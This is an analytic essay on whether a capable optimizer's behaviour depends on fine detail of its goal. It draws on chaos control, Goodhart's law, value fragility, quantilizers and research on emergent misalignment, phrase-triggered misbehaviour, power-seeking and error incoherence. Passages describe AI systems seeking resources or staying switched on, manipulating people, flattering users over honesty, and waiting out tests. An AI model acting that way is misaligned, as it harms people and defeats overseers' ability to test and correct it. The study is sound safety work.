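A new version of the study by Betley and colleagues, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned answers in up to about half of cases for some newer models. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, investigated why a model trained on one kind of harmful answer doesn't learn only that kind. They found that a model can learn the narrow behaviour if an extra penalty discourages changes elsewhere, but that the general version fits the training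 data more efficiently and small disturbances to the weights damage it less. This suggests that a change in the data can have broad effects because training favours the broad solution, even when a narrow one would fit the data equally well.

None of these studies shows that a model acquired a fixed goal. A model that gives hostile answers to only 20 per cent of selected questions isn't behaving consistently. When Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only if a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, its other answers were misaligned only when that phrase was present. Harmless answers to ordinary questions therefore can't rule out misalignment elsewhere, but behaviour that depends on a phrase in the prompt doesn't look much like the steady pursuit of one outcome.

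The change is also easy to undo, at least in some models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that a few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. They also found internal patterns in GPT-4o that resemble characters, including a "toxic persona" whose activity predicts misaligned answers. On this account, training changed which character the model tends to play. To show that a model has a fixed goal, researchers would have to find it pursuing the same outcome in many different settings and changing its methods when the usual ones failed.

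## How the cases compare

Each case so far turns a small difference into a large one, but by different means, and each leaves different things predictable.

| Case | What differs | What amplifies it | What stays predictable | Random or systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet cooled through T_c | A stray field | The field's growing influence at larger scales | Critical exponents, strength of the magnetization | Random, unless someone applies a field |
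| Billiard balls | The player's aim | Collisions | Energy, number of balls | Random |
| Planets | Mercury's position, by metres | Repeated gravitational pulls | The odds of a collision | Random |
| Weather | Molecular motion | Small eddies that disturb larger ones | Climate | Random |
| Bacteria | One mutation | Selection | Faster growth on glucose | Random in which mutations occur, systematic in which ones spread |
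| Choosing the most extreme number | The target, by 0.002 | The number of options | The winner is near one end or the other | Systematic |
| Reward functions | The reward for one state | Repeated visits, or a search that finds the state | A high score on the proxy | Systematic |
| Language model, rounding | The last digit of a sum | Near-ties between words | Average accuracy on a long test | Random |
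| Network training, perturbed weights | One weight in a million | Later training steps | Average accuracy | Random |
| Network training, changed reward or data | A sign, or the stated purpose of the examples | The same push at every step | Fluent text, or the same flawed code | Systematic |

The planets and the weather also respond systematically to some differences, such as relativity and extra carbon dioxide. Like an optimizer's target, these are part of the rule that governs the system at every moment, not part of its starting state.

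### Why a roulette wheel has steady odds

A system can amplify microscopic differences and still be predictable in some respects. In his book *Bigger than Chaos*, according to Schwarz's *Notes on Strevens, Bigger than Chaos*, the philosopher Michael Strevens tries to explain why very complex systems often show simple regularities, from the laws of thermodynamics to steady numbers of predators and prey.

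In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens explains the idea with a wheel like Poincaré's dial. The starting speeds that lead to red and those that lead to black alternate in narrow bands, so in any small range that covers several bands, about half the speeds lead to red. Strevens calls this property microconstancy and calls the fraction of speeds that lead to red the strike ratio. If the wheel is repainted so that a third of its sections are red, the strike ratio becomes one third. If the wheel wobbles as it turns, it may not be microconstant.

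Because neighbouring bands are almost equally likely, the strike ratio gives the odds for almost any croupier. If the bands are equally wide and a croupier's speeds become steadily rarer on both sides of one most common speed, the chances of red and black differ by no more than the chance of the most likely band. For example, if no band receives more than 2 per cent of the spins, the chance of red is between 49 and 51 per cent.

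The argument fails for a croupier whose speeds bunch up inside the red bands. Strevens therefore also requires that, in nearly all long series of spins, the speeds are spread roughly evenly within each small range. Faster spins make the bands narrower, which makes this requirement easier to meet.

He also wants to distinguish real odds from accidental frequencies. If an urn is half red and half white but 10,000 draws happen to give 90 per cent red, another 500 draws would still probably give about half red. The 1 per cent chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable looks like real odds by this test, since several sets of simulations agreed on it. One of Lenski's twelve populations began to use citrate, but this is much weaker evidence of a one-in-twelve chance, because nobody has run another twelve for as long.

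The optimizer that keeps the number furthest from its target has a single boundary instead of the wheel's fine bands. For any list of numbers, the boundary is the midpoint between the smallest and the largest. The optimizer keeps the largest number if the target is below the midpoint and the smallest if the target is above it. With 10,000 numbers drawn between 0 and 1, the midpoint is almost always very close to 0.5.

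Uncertainty about the target therefore doesn't produce steady odds. Suppose designers aim for 0.5, but their targets follow a bell curve centred on 0.49 with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 84 per cent of their optimizers end up on the high side. If the curve is centred on 0.51, only 16 per cent do. On a wheel with bands 0.002 wide, the same shift in the croupier's habits would leave the odds practically even.

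A search with many peaks may behave more like the wheel. In Chatterjee's random grids, a little noise replaces the best path with a very different one, so further small changes might switch some feature of the path back and forth. That feature could have stable odds, but Chatterjee's theorem doesn't prove this.

### Opening a window and changing the thermostat

An optimizer can resist disturbances in its surroundings and still depend heavily on its target. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* treats these as separate properties. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Unlike the definition used so far, this doesn't require the system to compare options, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies.

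Billiard balls on a table do not qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because if something nudges it into a slightly different orbit, the difference neither grows chaotically nor disappears.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2). Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. Overwriting the guess with 1.3 while the program is running only delays the result, but replacing the 2 in the formula with a 3 changes the result from 1.414 to 1.732. The program does not recover from every disturbance, although Flint writes that any first guess will do. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess above about 22.4 makes every step overshoot further than the last.

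A heated room shows how the two properties are connected. Suppose that a heater supplies g kilowatts for each degree the room is below the thermostat setting S. The room loses k kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the outdoor temperature, T_out. The temperature T stops changing when the heat gained equals the heat lost:

g(S − T) = k(T − T_out), so T = (gS + kT_out)/(g + k).

The room's temperature is a weighted average of the setting and the outdoor temperature. In the next table it is 5 °C outside, the setting is 20 °C, and k is 0.1 with the window closed and 0.2 with it open.

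| Heater response g (kW per degree) | Window closed | Window open | Window closed, setting raised to 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 °C | 10.0 °C | 13.5 °C |
| 1 | 18.6 °C | 17.5 °C | 20.5 °C |
| 10 | 19.9 °C | 19.7 °C | 21.8 °C |

With the strongest heater response, opening the window lowers the indoor temperature by about 0.15 degrees, while raising the setting by 2 degrees raises the indoor temperature by 1.98. The weights on the outdoor temperature and the setting always add up to 1, so a stronger response reduces the first and increases the second by the same amount.

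This works only while the heater has spare power. If it can supply at most 3 kilowatts and enough windows are open to raise k to 0.4, the room stays at 12.5 °C whether the setting is 20 or 22.

The thermostat doesn't amplify errors in its setting, since a setting half a degree too high makes the room about half a degree too warm. Amplification requires more than dependence on a target, such as the near-tie between the two ends of a list of numbers.

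Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target without making it worse at reaching targets. A robot that moves a vase is retargetable because its destination is stored in a few memory cells, while a ball in a valley is not retargetable. A tree is in between, since giving it a different leaf shape would mean changing the DNA in all its cells at once. Adding a robot to the valley helps the ball get past obstacles but also makes the outcome depend on the robot's code. Flipping a single sign in that code could make the robot carry the ball to the highest point. Many other microscopic changes would break the robot, so a retargetable system isn't necessarily easy to retarget by accident.

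### How the measure decides what is small

OpenAI's reversed sign was a tiny edit to the code, but it made the largest possible change to the reward function that keeps its overall size the same. The distance between two reward functions r and r′ can't exceed the sum of their sizes, and it equals that sum when r′ = −r.

Reversing the sign of the heater's response, so that it runs when the room is warmer than the setting instead of colder, makes the balance point unstable. The system then amplifies small temperature differences instead of removing them. With g = 10, k = 0.1 and at most 3 kilowatts of heat, a room that starts above about 20.15 °C warms to 35 °C, and one that starts below that cools to the outdoor temperature of 5 °C.

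Even if we ignore the code and compare only the targets, the answer depends on the measure. Suppose a million states have values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an optimizer picks the state with the highest score.

| Change to the scores | Average disagreement | Largest disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All doubled | 0.5 | 1 | Same choice as before |
| Order reversed (1 minus the value) | 0.5 | 1 | Worst state |
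| Worst state scored just above 1, the rest correct | 0.000001 | 1 | Worst state |
| All off by at most 0.002 | 0.002 or less | 0.002 or less | At most 0.004 below the best |

A perfect optimizer's choice depends on how the target ranks the states. Doubling the scores keeps the ranking, so the choice doesn't change, but reversing them leads the optimizer to the worst state. Both numerical measures give the same value for these two changes. An error in one state is tiny when averaged over all states but large in that state, and a strong optimizer goes there.

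A low average disagreement still provides some protection when the optimizer is weaker. If the optimizer draws n states at random and keeps the highest scorer, the expected disagreement at its choice is at most n times the average, because the chosen state's disagreement can't exceed the total for all n draws. With one wrong state in a million, choosing the best of 1,000 gives an expected disagreement of at most 0.001. Choosing the best of a million gives a 63 per cent chance of drawing the wrong state, and the optimizer picks it whenever it appears.

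Strevens notes that a roulette wheel, too, is microconstant only relative to a way of measuring its starting state. Redrawing the scale of speeds to make every red band twice as wide as every black one would change the strike ratio for red to two thirds. But a real croupier's speeds would then fill the red bands only half as densely as the black ones, so the odds would stay even and no longer match the strike ratio.

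### Steering a chaotic system with small pushes

If small differences decide an outcome, someone who controls one of them may be able to choose the outcome. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) showed in *Controlling Chaos* how to do this by slightly adjusting one setting of a chaotic system. Such a system typically has infinitely many cycles, and it would repeat any of them forever if it started exactly on that cycle. All of the cycles are unstable, so the system soon drifts away without these adjustments, which keep it on a chosen cycle.

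1. Find a useful cycle from a record of the system's past behaviour. No equations are necessary.
2. Wait until the system happens to come close to that cycle.
3. Measure its deviation u in the direction in which deviations grow.
4. Adjust the setting by an amount p that should bring the next deviation to zero.
5. Measure and adjust again on every round, because noise keeps pushing the system away.

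If each round multiplies the deviation by λ, and changing the setting by p shifts the cycle itself by gp, the next deviation is

λu + (1 − λ)gp.

Setting this to zero gives p = λu/((λ − 1)g). The adjustment is proportional to the deviation, so it stays small while the system stays close to the cycle.

In the paper's numerical example, λ is about −1.92, so each round nearly doubles the deviation and reverses its direction. Smaller adjustments mean a longer wait, because the system must first come closer to the cycle by itself. By the paper's formula, cutting the maximum adjustment to a tenth makes the average wait about 15 times as long. Strong noise sometimes knocks the system off its cycle, and it then moves chaotically until it returns.

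Ott and colleagues saw chaos as a potential advantage. Small adjustments can keep a chaotic system on any of many cycles, but they have little effect on a system that already follows a stable cycle. Experimenters soon controlled a physical system this way and switched it between two cycles.

Spaceflight engineers had already used a similar sensitivity. NASA launched the probe ISEE-3 in 1978 to study the solar wind, and later sent it to the comet Giacobini-Zinner, where it passed through the tail in September 1985. *Using chaos to guide a spacecraft to the Moon* (2000) explains that small corrections were enough because the motion of a probe under the gravity of two larger bodies is very sensitive to its starting state. The journey still took 37 engine manoeuvres and five passes by the Moon, according to HyperPhysics' *Comet Giacobini-Zinner*. The probe had 75 per cent of its 91 kilograms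 of fuel left when its original mission ended, according to Drew Ex Machina's *ICE the first comet flyby*.

The state of Lorenz's three-equation system circles one of two centres for a while, then switches to the other. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep it circling the same centre. Their controller received only inaccurate measurements and made three forecasts from slightly different estimates of the state. If any forecast showed a switch, the controller compared it with one that didn't and used the difference to choose a series of small pushes.

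Pushes of about 3 per cent of the measurement error could keep the system on the chosen side throughout a run of 8,000 time steps. Random pushes didn't work, and larger pushes were not always better. The controller also depended on forecasts, though they didn't have to cover the whole run. It rarely succeeded with forecasts shorter than about two and a half loops, and worked well with forecasts of four.

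A controller can also leave most of a chaotic motion alone. *Uncovering Extreme Event Mechanisms for Prediction and Control with Sensitivity-Balanced Projections* (2026) describes a simulated fluid that occasionally produces violent bursts. Its ordinary states form a ring when plotted with two well-chosen variables, and the bursts occur inside the ring. The controller corrected only the distance from the centre and let the state move freely around the ring. In a test from one new starting state, no bursts occurred, and the squared size of the control signal never exceeded about 0.5 per cent of the flow's.

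Neither experiment shows that anyone can steer real weather, which has far more variables than these systems. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) claims the first use of this kind of forecast-based control in a realistic simulation of the atmosphere.

### Chaos as a limit on prediction and control

The predictability horizon limits control as well as prediction. An unmeasured error grows as fast as a deliberate push of the same size, so an agent can't use one tiny push to choose an exact outcome far beyond the range of its forecasts and has to keep measuring and correcting instead.

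Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued that chaos limits even a superintelligent AI. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Chess leaves a lot of room to improve on human play, and computers have done so. In pinball, no player, however intelligent, can predict where the ball will go after more than a few bounces. A machine could still outplay people by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

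The same page discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence gives less of an advantage over long periods, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. If so, people using narrower AI systems might compete with a superintelligent one. AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because finding good rules of thumb also takes intelligence and many things that people predict badly are not inherently unpredictable. Chaos may therefore reduce the advantage of greater intelligence without removing it.

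According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), the controller of a chaotic system must be able to act on the same kind of quantity as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, and must correct errors faster than the Lyapunov time. Both conditions could be very hard to meet in a human brain. Where neurons behave chaotically, their Lyapunov time is usually less than a second. If chaos amplified molecular noise until it affected behaviour, a controller would need to make molecular corrections inside the brain. If the noise averaged out at some intermediate scale, the controller would only have to deal with disturbances from outside the brain.

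Nobody knows whether the brain as a whole behaves regularly or chaotically. AI Impacts reviewed evidence of both, sometimes in the same tissue. The retina, for example, responds regularly to a light that flashes fewer than 9 times a second, and chaotically above about 15. Researchers disagree about whether normal electrical activity across the whole brain is chaotic or just noisy.

Heninger concludes that chaos could prevent an AI system from manipulating someone by simulating their brain and testing messages on the copy, since the copy would soon behave differently from the original. That would rule out plans that depend on one person's exact response to one remark. The system could still use statistics to find messages that persuade most people, or watch how someone responds and try again, which doesn't require predicting the response.

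## Does a capable optimizer's behaviour depend on the fine detail of its goal?

Engineers usually predict what an AI system will do from coarse facts, such as its scores on standard tasks, the requests it refuses and how often it makes things up. Let M be these facts, m the system's complete goal content, and F some large-scale result of its work. The coarse facts are enough if P(F | M, m) ≈ P(F | M), the same condition that lets a boiler engineer ignore the molecules. There is a four-premise argument that this condition will fail as AI systems improve.

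1. A coarse theory of an AI system's behaviour keeps the variables that made a difference in tests and leaves out the rest.
2. Goals that produce the same behaviour in tests can differ in their finer content.
3. The more strongly a system optimizes, the more its results depend on that finer content.
4. More capable systems optimize more strongly, and they choose among options that nobody has tested.

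If all four premises are true, the coarse theory can fail where people most need it. The optimizer that keeps the number furthest from 0.499 is a small example, because rounding its target to 0.50 matters only in a large search. Determining whether the premises hold for real AI systems is much harder.

### Value fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the best-known case that small differences between goals can decide how the future turns out. He claimed in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by minds whose goals come in detail from human morality. Each of his examples is a mind that has all human values but one.

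- A mind without boredom replays a single, highly refined experience for ever.
- A mind that values good feelings, but not whether they match reality, feels that it has made discoveries and found love when it has done neither.
- A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky was not sure that such a mind is possible.)

He did not think that every single omission would ruin the future, only that more than one would.

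The economist Robin Hanson had read all the essays behind this conclusion and still disagreed. In the comments (*What is human morals and metamorals?*), he asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values instead of others. Yudkowsky replied that people judge the path of evolution by the values it gave them, so it looks fortunate to them. He compared hoping for a good future without the right goals to having faith in a lottery ticket, because the space of possibilities is big, the target is small and the aim is poor.

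The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a more formal argument in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. The closest he found is a version of Goodhart's law, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Among familiar options, a slightly wrong goal and the right one mostly agree.
2. Extreme optimization searches a far larger range of options, where the agreement breaks down.
3. The fact that an outcome scores as high as possible on the wrong goal then reveals nothing about its true value.
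4. One should therefore expect that outcome to be about as good as a random one. A random arrangement of matter is worth very little to most people.

Carlsmith does not consider this airtight, because it does not explain when or why the agreement breaks down. He also cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are rather special kinds of slight difference.

A small calculation supports Grace. Suppose a good future needs happiness and novelty, and an agent spends a share x of its resources on happiness and the rest, y, on novelty. Let the value be √x + √y if the two add, so that each extra unit of either helps less than the last, and √(xy) if they multiply. The best split is half and half in both cases.

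| Agent's split | Share of the best possible value, if the ingredients add | Share of the best possible value, if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 55 / 45 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 90 / 10 | 89% | 60% |
| 100 / 0 | 71% | 0% |

Dividing resources slightly wrongly among the ingredients of a good outcome does almost no harm. All the value is lost only if an ingredient is missing and the others are worthless without it, as in Yudkowsky's examples. However, a small error in the agent's goal can remove an ingredient entirely if that goal lacks diminishing returns. For example, an agent that maximizes x + 0.99y, where x is happiness and y is another ingredient, spends everything on happiness, even though the two weights differ by only 1 per cent.

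Carlsmith also points out that the formal argument puts no limit on which differences count, so it should apply between people too. Some of his friends would happily accept a life of perfect experiences in a machine, which is one of Yudkowsky's ruined futures. Even people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree slightly about which pleasure is best. The argument implies that if each of them optimized the universe for their preferred pleasure, each would find the others' results nearly worthless. Carlsmith doubts that people's values are so badly matched. If they aren't, he suggests, that may help show how much the argument applies to AI systems.

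In the scenario behind these worries, an agent rapidly becomes very powerful, turns its mixed motives into one consistent goal, and rearranges everything within reach to maximize that goal, with nobody able to stop it. Carlsmith thinks these assumptions are open to question.

### Predictions that hold for most goals

We can make some predictions about an AI system without testing it or knowing its goal. Agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue the same means, such as gathering resources and staying switched on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) treats it as a property of a broad family of decision rules, including some that do not simply maximize.

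Counting outcomes explains much of why an agent's behaviour can be predicted without knowing the detail of its goal. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a single final outcome, and the other lets it reach any of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, its favourite is behind the second door nine times out of ten. An observer who knows nothing about the goal can therefore be 90 per cent confident that the agent will choose the second door.

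However, the prediction reveals little about the final outcome. Identifying one of ten equally likely outcomes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the choice of door provides only 0.47 bits on average. If the second door leaves 999 outcomes open instead of nine, the observer can predict the choice with 99.9 per cent confidence, but the choice then provides an average of only 0.011 of the roughly 10 bits needed. A prediction that covers more goals gives less information about which of them the agent has.

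John Wentworth connects this with coarse-graining. In a long strategy video game, the exact positions of a player's units soon stop mattering, because the player can move them anywhere, but the resources the player has gathered still limit what is possible much later. Resources are thus a large-scale variable with lasting influence, and agents with different goals compete for them.

How an AI system gathers resources may matter more to the people affected than what it finally does with them. If it takes the resources people live on, almost every final outcome is bad for them, and a forecaster can predict this from a coarse theory without knowing the fine detail of the system's goal.

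The figure of 90 per cent also assumes that every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely, but training does not produce goals at random. A strong aversion to taking what belongs to others, or a goal that can be achieved with very little, could lead a system through the first door. The forecast therefore depends on the content of the goals that training tends to produce.

### Shared concepts and different trade-offs

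Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis suggests that goals can differ in fewer ways than one might fear. It holds that the world favours certain summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, and that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones. In one of his examples, a transistor's exact voltage makes no difference a few thousandths of a millimetre away, where all that matters is whether the transistor is on or off.

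Suppose the state X of an object affects distant things only through a summary f(X). An agent whose goal concerns only those distant things is then indifferent between any two states with the same summary. Most conceivable differences between goals, such as a preference for one arrangement of air molecules over another, would never arise among such agents.

The evidence for shared concepts comes mostly from networks trained on similar material, such as photographs and text that people produced. It is good for simple features like edges and curves, but weaker for concepts such as "dog". We can infer little from it about minds in general, but that may not matter much here, because the AI systems in question learn from the same material.

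Even a complete set of shared concepts doesn't determine how to make trade-offs. Two people can agree on what temperature is and still disagree about how warm a room should be. Yudkowsky's mind without boredom could understand boredom as well as anyone does, yet give it no weight. These weights concern large-scale things, but they are microscopic detail whenever the description in use leaves them out.

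Tests can easily miss small differences in an optimizer's goal. Suppose that an assistant's training rewards both honest answers and satisfied users, and that honest answers satisfy users in every test. The tests then can't show how much user satisfaction the assistant would give up for honesty. That becomes visible only when flattery would satisfy users more than the truth, and a more capable assistant may find such cases more often.

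The table above shows, though, that some disagreement about trade-offs is harmless. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore helps most under three conditions that shared concepts alone don't guarantee: people's values have diminishing returns, the agent's goal does too, and no important ingredient has a weight near zero.

### The pull towards simple goals

Training is more likely to produce some of the goals that fit the tests than others. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so if one goal is much simpler than the others, most training runs may arrive at it. The trained network's behaviour in new situations would then be easier to predict, because fewer fine details of its goal would depend on chance.

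The simplest goal that fits the training data may not be the intended one. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected in *Magical Categories* that such a machine would tile the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Smiles are much simpler to detect than happiness, and the two appear together in nearly any collection of photographs.

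*Complexity of value*, a reference article, argues that engineers would need to include a large amount of data if they had to finish an AI system's preferences in advance, without letting it learn more from people, because no short list of preferences leads to acceptable results. This does not rule out a short goal that refers to people for the rest, such as doing what they would approve of. A language model has already learned a great deal about people from text, so a goal like that may be simple for it. But "do what gets a high rating from people" is about equally simple and would pass most of the same tests.

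Experiments give mixed evidence on how far a pull toward simplicity determines a network's behaviour. The 100 copies of BERT were trained on the same data but disagreed on unfamiliar cases, which suggests that simplicity does not determine everything. However, the broad misalignment that followed training on insecure code looks like a result of this pull. Simplicity may therefore determine the broad character of a network's behaviour more reliably than its details.

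### Optimizing less strongly

Several different mechanisms make results depend more on the target as optimization becomes stronger. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four forms of Goodhart's law, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power:

- Regressional: the highest scorer is partly just lucky, like the largest of Biau's estimates.
- Causal: the optimizer raises the score in a way that has no effect on the real goal.
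- Extremal: the highest scores occur in unusual situations, where the proxy and the goal no longer go together.
- Adversarial: another agent, or some part of the system itself, deliberately exploits the proxy.

Mild tests are a poor way to find the adversarial form, because an adversary has a reason to wait until the tests are over.

If strong optimization causes the trouble, one response is to build systems that optimize less. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed one such system, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks the actions by expected score, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

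Taylor proved that the expected cost of using a quantilizer is at most 1/q times that of sampling an action from the base distribution.

1. Suppose that an action has probability p under the base distribution.
2. The quantilizer discards all but a fraction q of the total probability and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1. No action's probability can therefore rise above p/q.
3. Multiply each action's cost by its probability and add up the results. If no cost is negative, the total can't exceed 1/q times the original total.

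This proof doesn't use the target, so the limit holds however wrong the target is. The limit has the same form as the earlier one for an optimizer that keeps the best of n random draws, with 1/q in place of n.

For example, suppose there are a million equally likely actions. One is a catastrophe that the target mistakenly ranks first. The target scores all the others correctly, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column assumes the catastrophe has a value of −1,000.

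| Fraction q | Average value of the ordinary actions it picks | Chance of catastrophe | Overall expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the base distribution) | 0.50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.94 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.89 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 1,000 | about 0 |
| 0.000001 (maximizer) | none picked | certain | −1,000 |

Limiting optimization makes the difference between this flawed target and a correct one nearly irrelevant. A maximizer with the flawed target never chooses the same action as a maximizer with the correct one. But two quantilizers with q = 0.01, one with each target, each pick from 10,000 actions, 9,999 of which are the same, so the error changes the choice only once in 10,000 times.

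This protection depends on disastrous actions being rare in the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* compares the idea to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, then asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. If one in ten of the actions people ordinarily take in some situation were disastrous, the limit for q = 0.1 would allow a 100% chance of disaster.

Unusually good actions are also rare in a distribution based on people. Suppose a person would come up with the best plan for curing a disease once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks that plan at most once in 100 million attempts. Picking it reliably requires a q of about one in a billion, but then the limit on expected harm is a billion times the base distribution's expected harm, which offers no real protection. As the system becomes more capable than the people it imitates,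 its behaviour again depends on the fine detail of its goal.

MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. This is because the limits on individual choices multiply. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, each with a 10 per cent chance under the base distribution. People would carry out the whole plan about once in a million times. If each harmful step always makes up the top-scoring tenth of the available actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses one step at a time carries out the plan every time.

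A quantilizer might also decide to build a maximizer to do its work. MIRI answers that it would avoid this if the base distribution made that action very unlikely. *Quantilization*, a later reference page, describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

Limiting optimization also makes systems less useful, which gives developers another reason not to do it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a general limit would probably not be worth the lost usefulness, because it would restrict planning and execution on every task, including harmless ones. The paper gives more support to limiting how far ahead a system plans. Training that rewards only results within a short horizon gives the system less incentive to learn elaborate schemes. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, language model agents trained this way, with approval of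 each step as feedback, avoided multi-step reward hacking.

Making an optimizer stronger therefore doesn't have to make the fine detail of its goal decisive. But the known ways to prevent this sacrifice some capability, and competition discourages developers from accepting that loss.

### Are trained networks maximizers at all?

Some critics doubt that trained networks maximize any fixed goal. OpenAI trained GPT-3 intensively to predict text accurately, yet GPT-3 does not try to make text more predictable. Some of these critics instead expect a trained system to have many partial goals whose strength depends on the situation. Two such mixtures of goals can overlap. If a very powerful system gave human welfare even a small weight and divided its resources accordingly, people might do quite well, because supporting them would take only a tiny share of those resources. Others reply that goals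 can differ in so many ways that two similar-looking mixtures may hardly overlap.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistently language models fail. They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its answers average 10, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the consistent model and 1 for the inconsistent one. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should have low error-incoherence.

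The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Among attempts at the same question, the longer half had clearly more incoherent errors but about the same accuracy, so the pattern was not just due to hard questions taking longer.

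Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors were about as incoherent as the smaller models' or more so, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Bias shrank faster than variance as network size increased. The networks appeared to learn the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

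Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. They point out that variance usually builds up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it, and that turning a general system into an optimizer of one fixed target takes considerable effort.

The results are less reassuring than they sound, partly because incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance. If total error falls from 10 to 2 while variance falls from 4 to 1.6, incoherence doubles from 40 to 80 per cent even though the model has become less erratic. The tests also measured mistakes on questions with known right answers, so they could not detect a goal that differs from the intended one only in unfamiliar situations. The models date from 2025, and developers have since released much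 more capable ones.

Inconsistent answers can also hide a consistent error. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, so its incoherence is 90 per cent. Averaging 32 independent answers cuts the variance to about 0.28 but doesn't change the bias, so incoherence falls to 22 per cent. Hägele and colleagues saw this pattern when they averaged answers from o4-mini. They note that averaging is often impossible for real-world actions, which people can't always undo, but they expect other kinds of error correction to help too. Making an AI system more reliable removes noise first, so any remaining bias accounts for more of the error.

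They raise a related concern themselves. Their tasks had well-specified targets, so the models had little opportunity to learn a wrong one. They worry that where the training target differs from the intended one, this difference would come to account for most of the error as capable models become better at everything else. This concern is very close to the argument in four premises, even though it comes from the work that critics of that argument would most like to cite.

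*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports steadier behaviour on a simpler task. The researchers asked a language model to move towards a goal square on a grid with obstacles and compared its moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse on harder grids, but it still performed well when they changed a grid without making it harder. Inside the network they found a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map, so it could represent a goal and act on it. But the researchers had supplied the goal, so the experiment can't show whether training gives models lasting goals of their own. The paper also notes that there is no established method for reliably working out an agent's goals.

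A capable system also need not pursue its goal without limit. A system that aims to make at least one paperclip can stop after the first, unlike one that aims to make as many as possible, which never has a reason to stop. Making either system more capable helps it achieve its goal but does not change the first goal into the second.

The evidence so far counts against the idea that the language models of 2025 steadily maximized a fixed target. It counts less against the claim that more capable systems select more strongly among untested options, because users and developers can do some of the selecting themselves by running a model many times and keeping the highest-scoring result. The selection then depends on their scoring rule, which may contain errors, as well as on anything inside the model.

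Even strong selection by one system decides the future only if nothing else can stop it. A commenter on *Value is Fragile* agreed that a badly chosen goal would lead to a dull universe if one agent optimized it relentlessly, but added that doing so requires an overwhelming and lasting advantage over everyone else. Without that advantage, agents with different goals have to compete. It isn't clear how much this helps people, since several powerful agents might divide the world between them and each optimize its own part.

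### A few parameters or very many

A magnet has only two relevant parameters, and an experimenter can measure both. If goal content works like that, the coarse theory needs only a few extra variables. The "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o is some evidence for this. If a handful of such patterns determine how a system treats people, engineers can track them during training and predict much of its behaviour in untested situations. They would need to measure the patterns accurately, because with a stronger optimizer, smaller measurement errors lead to large prediction errors.

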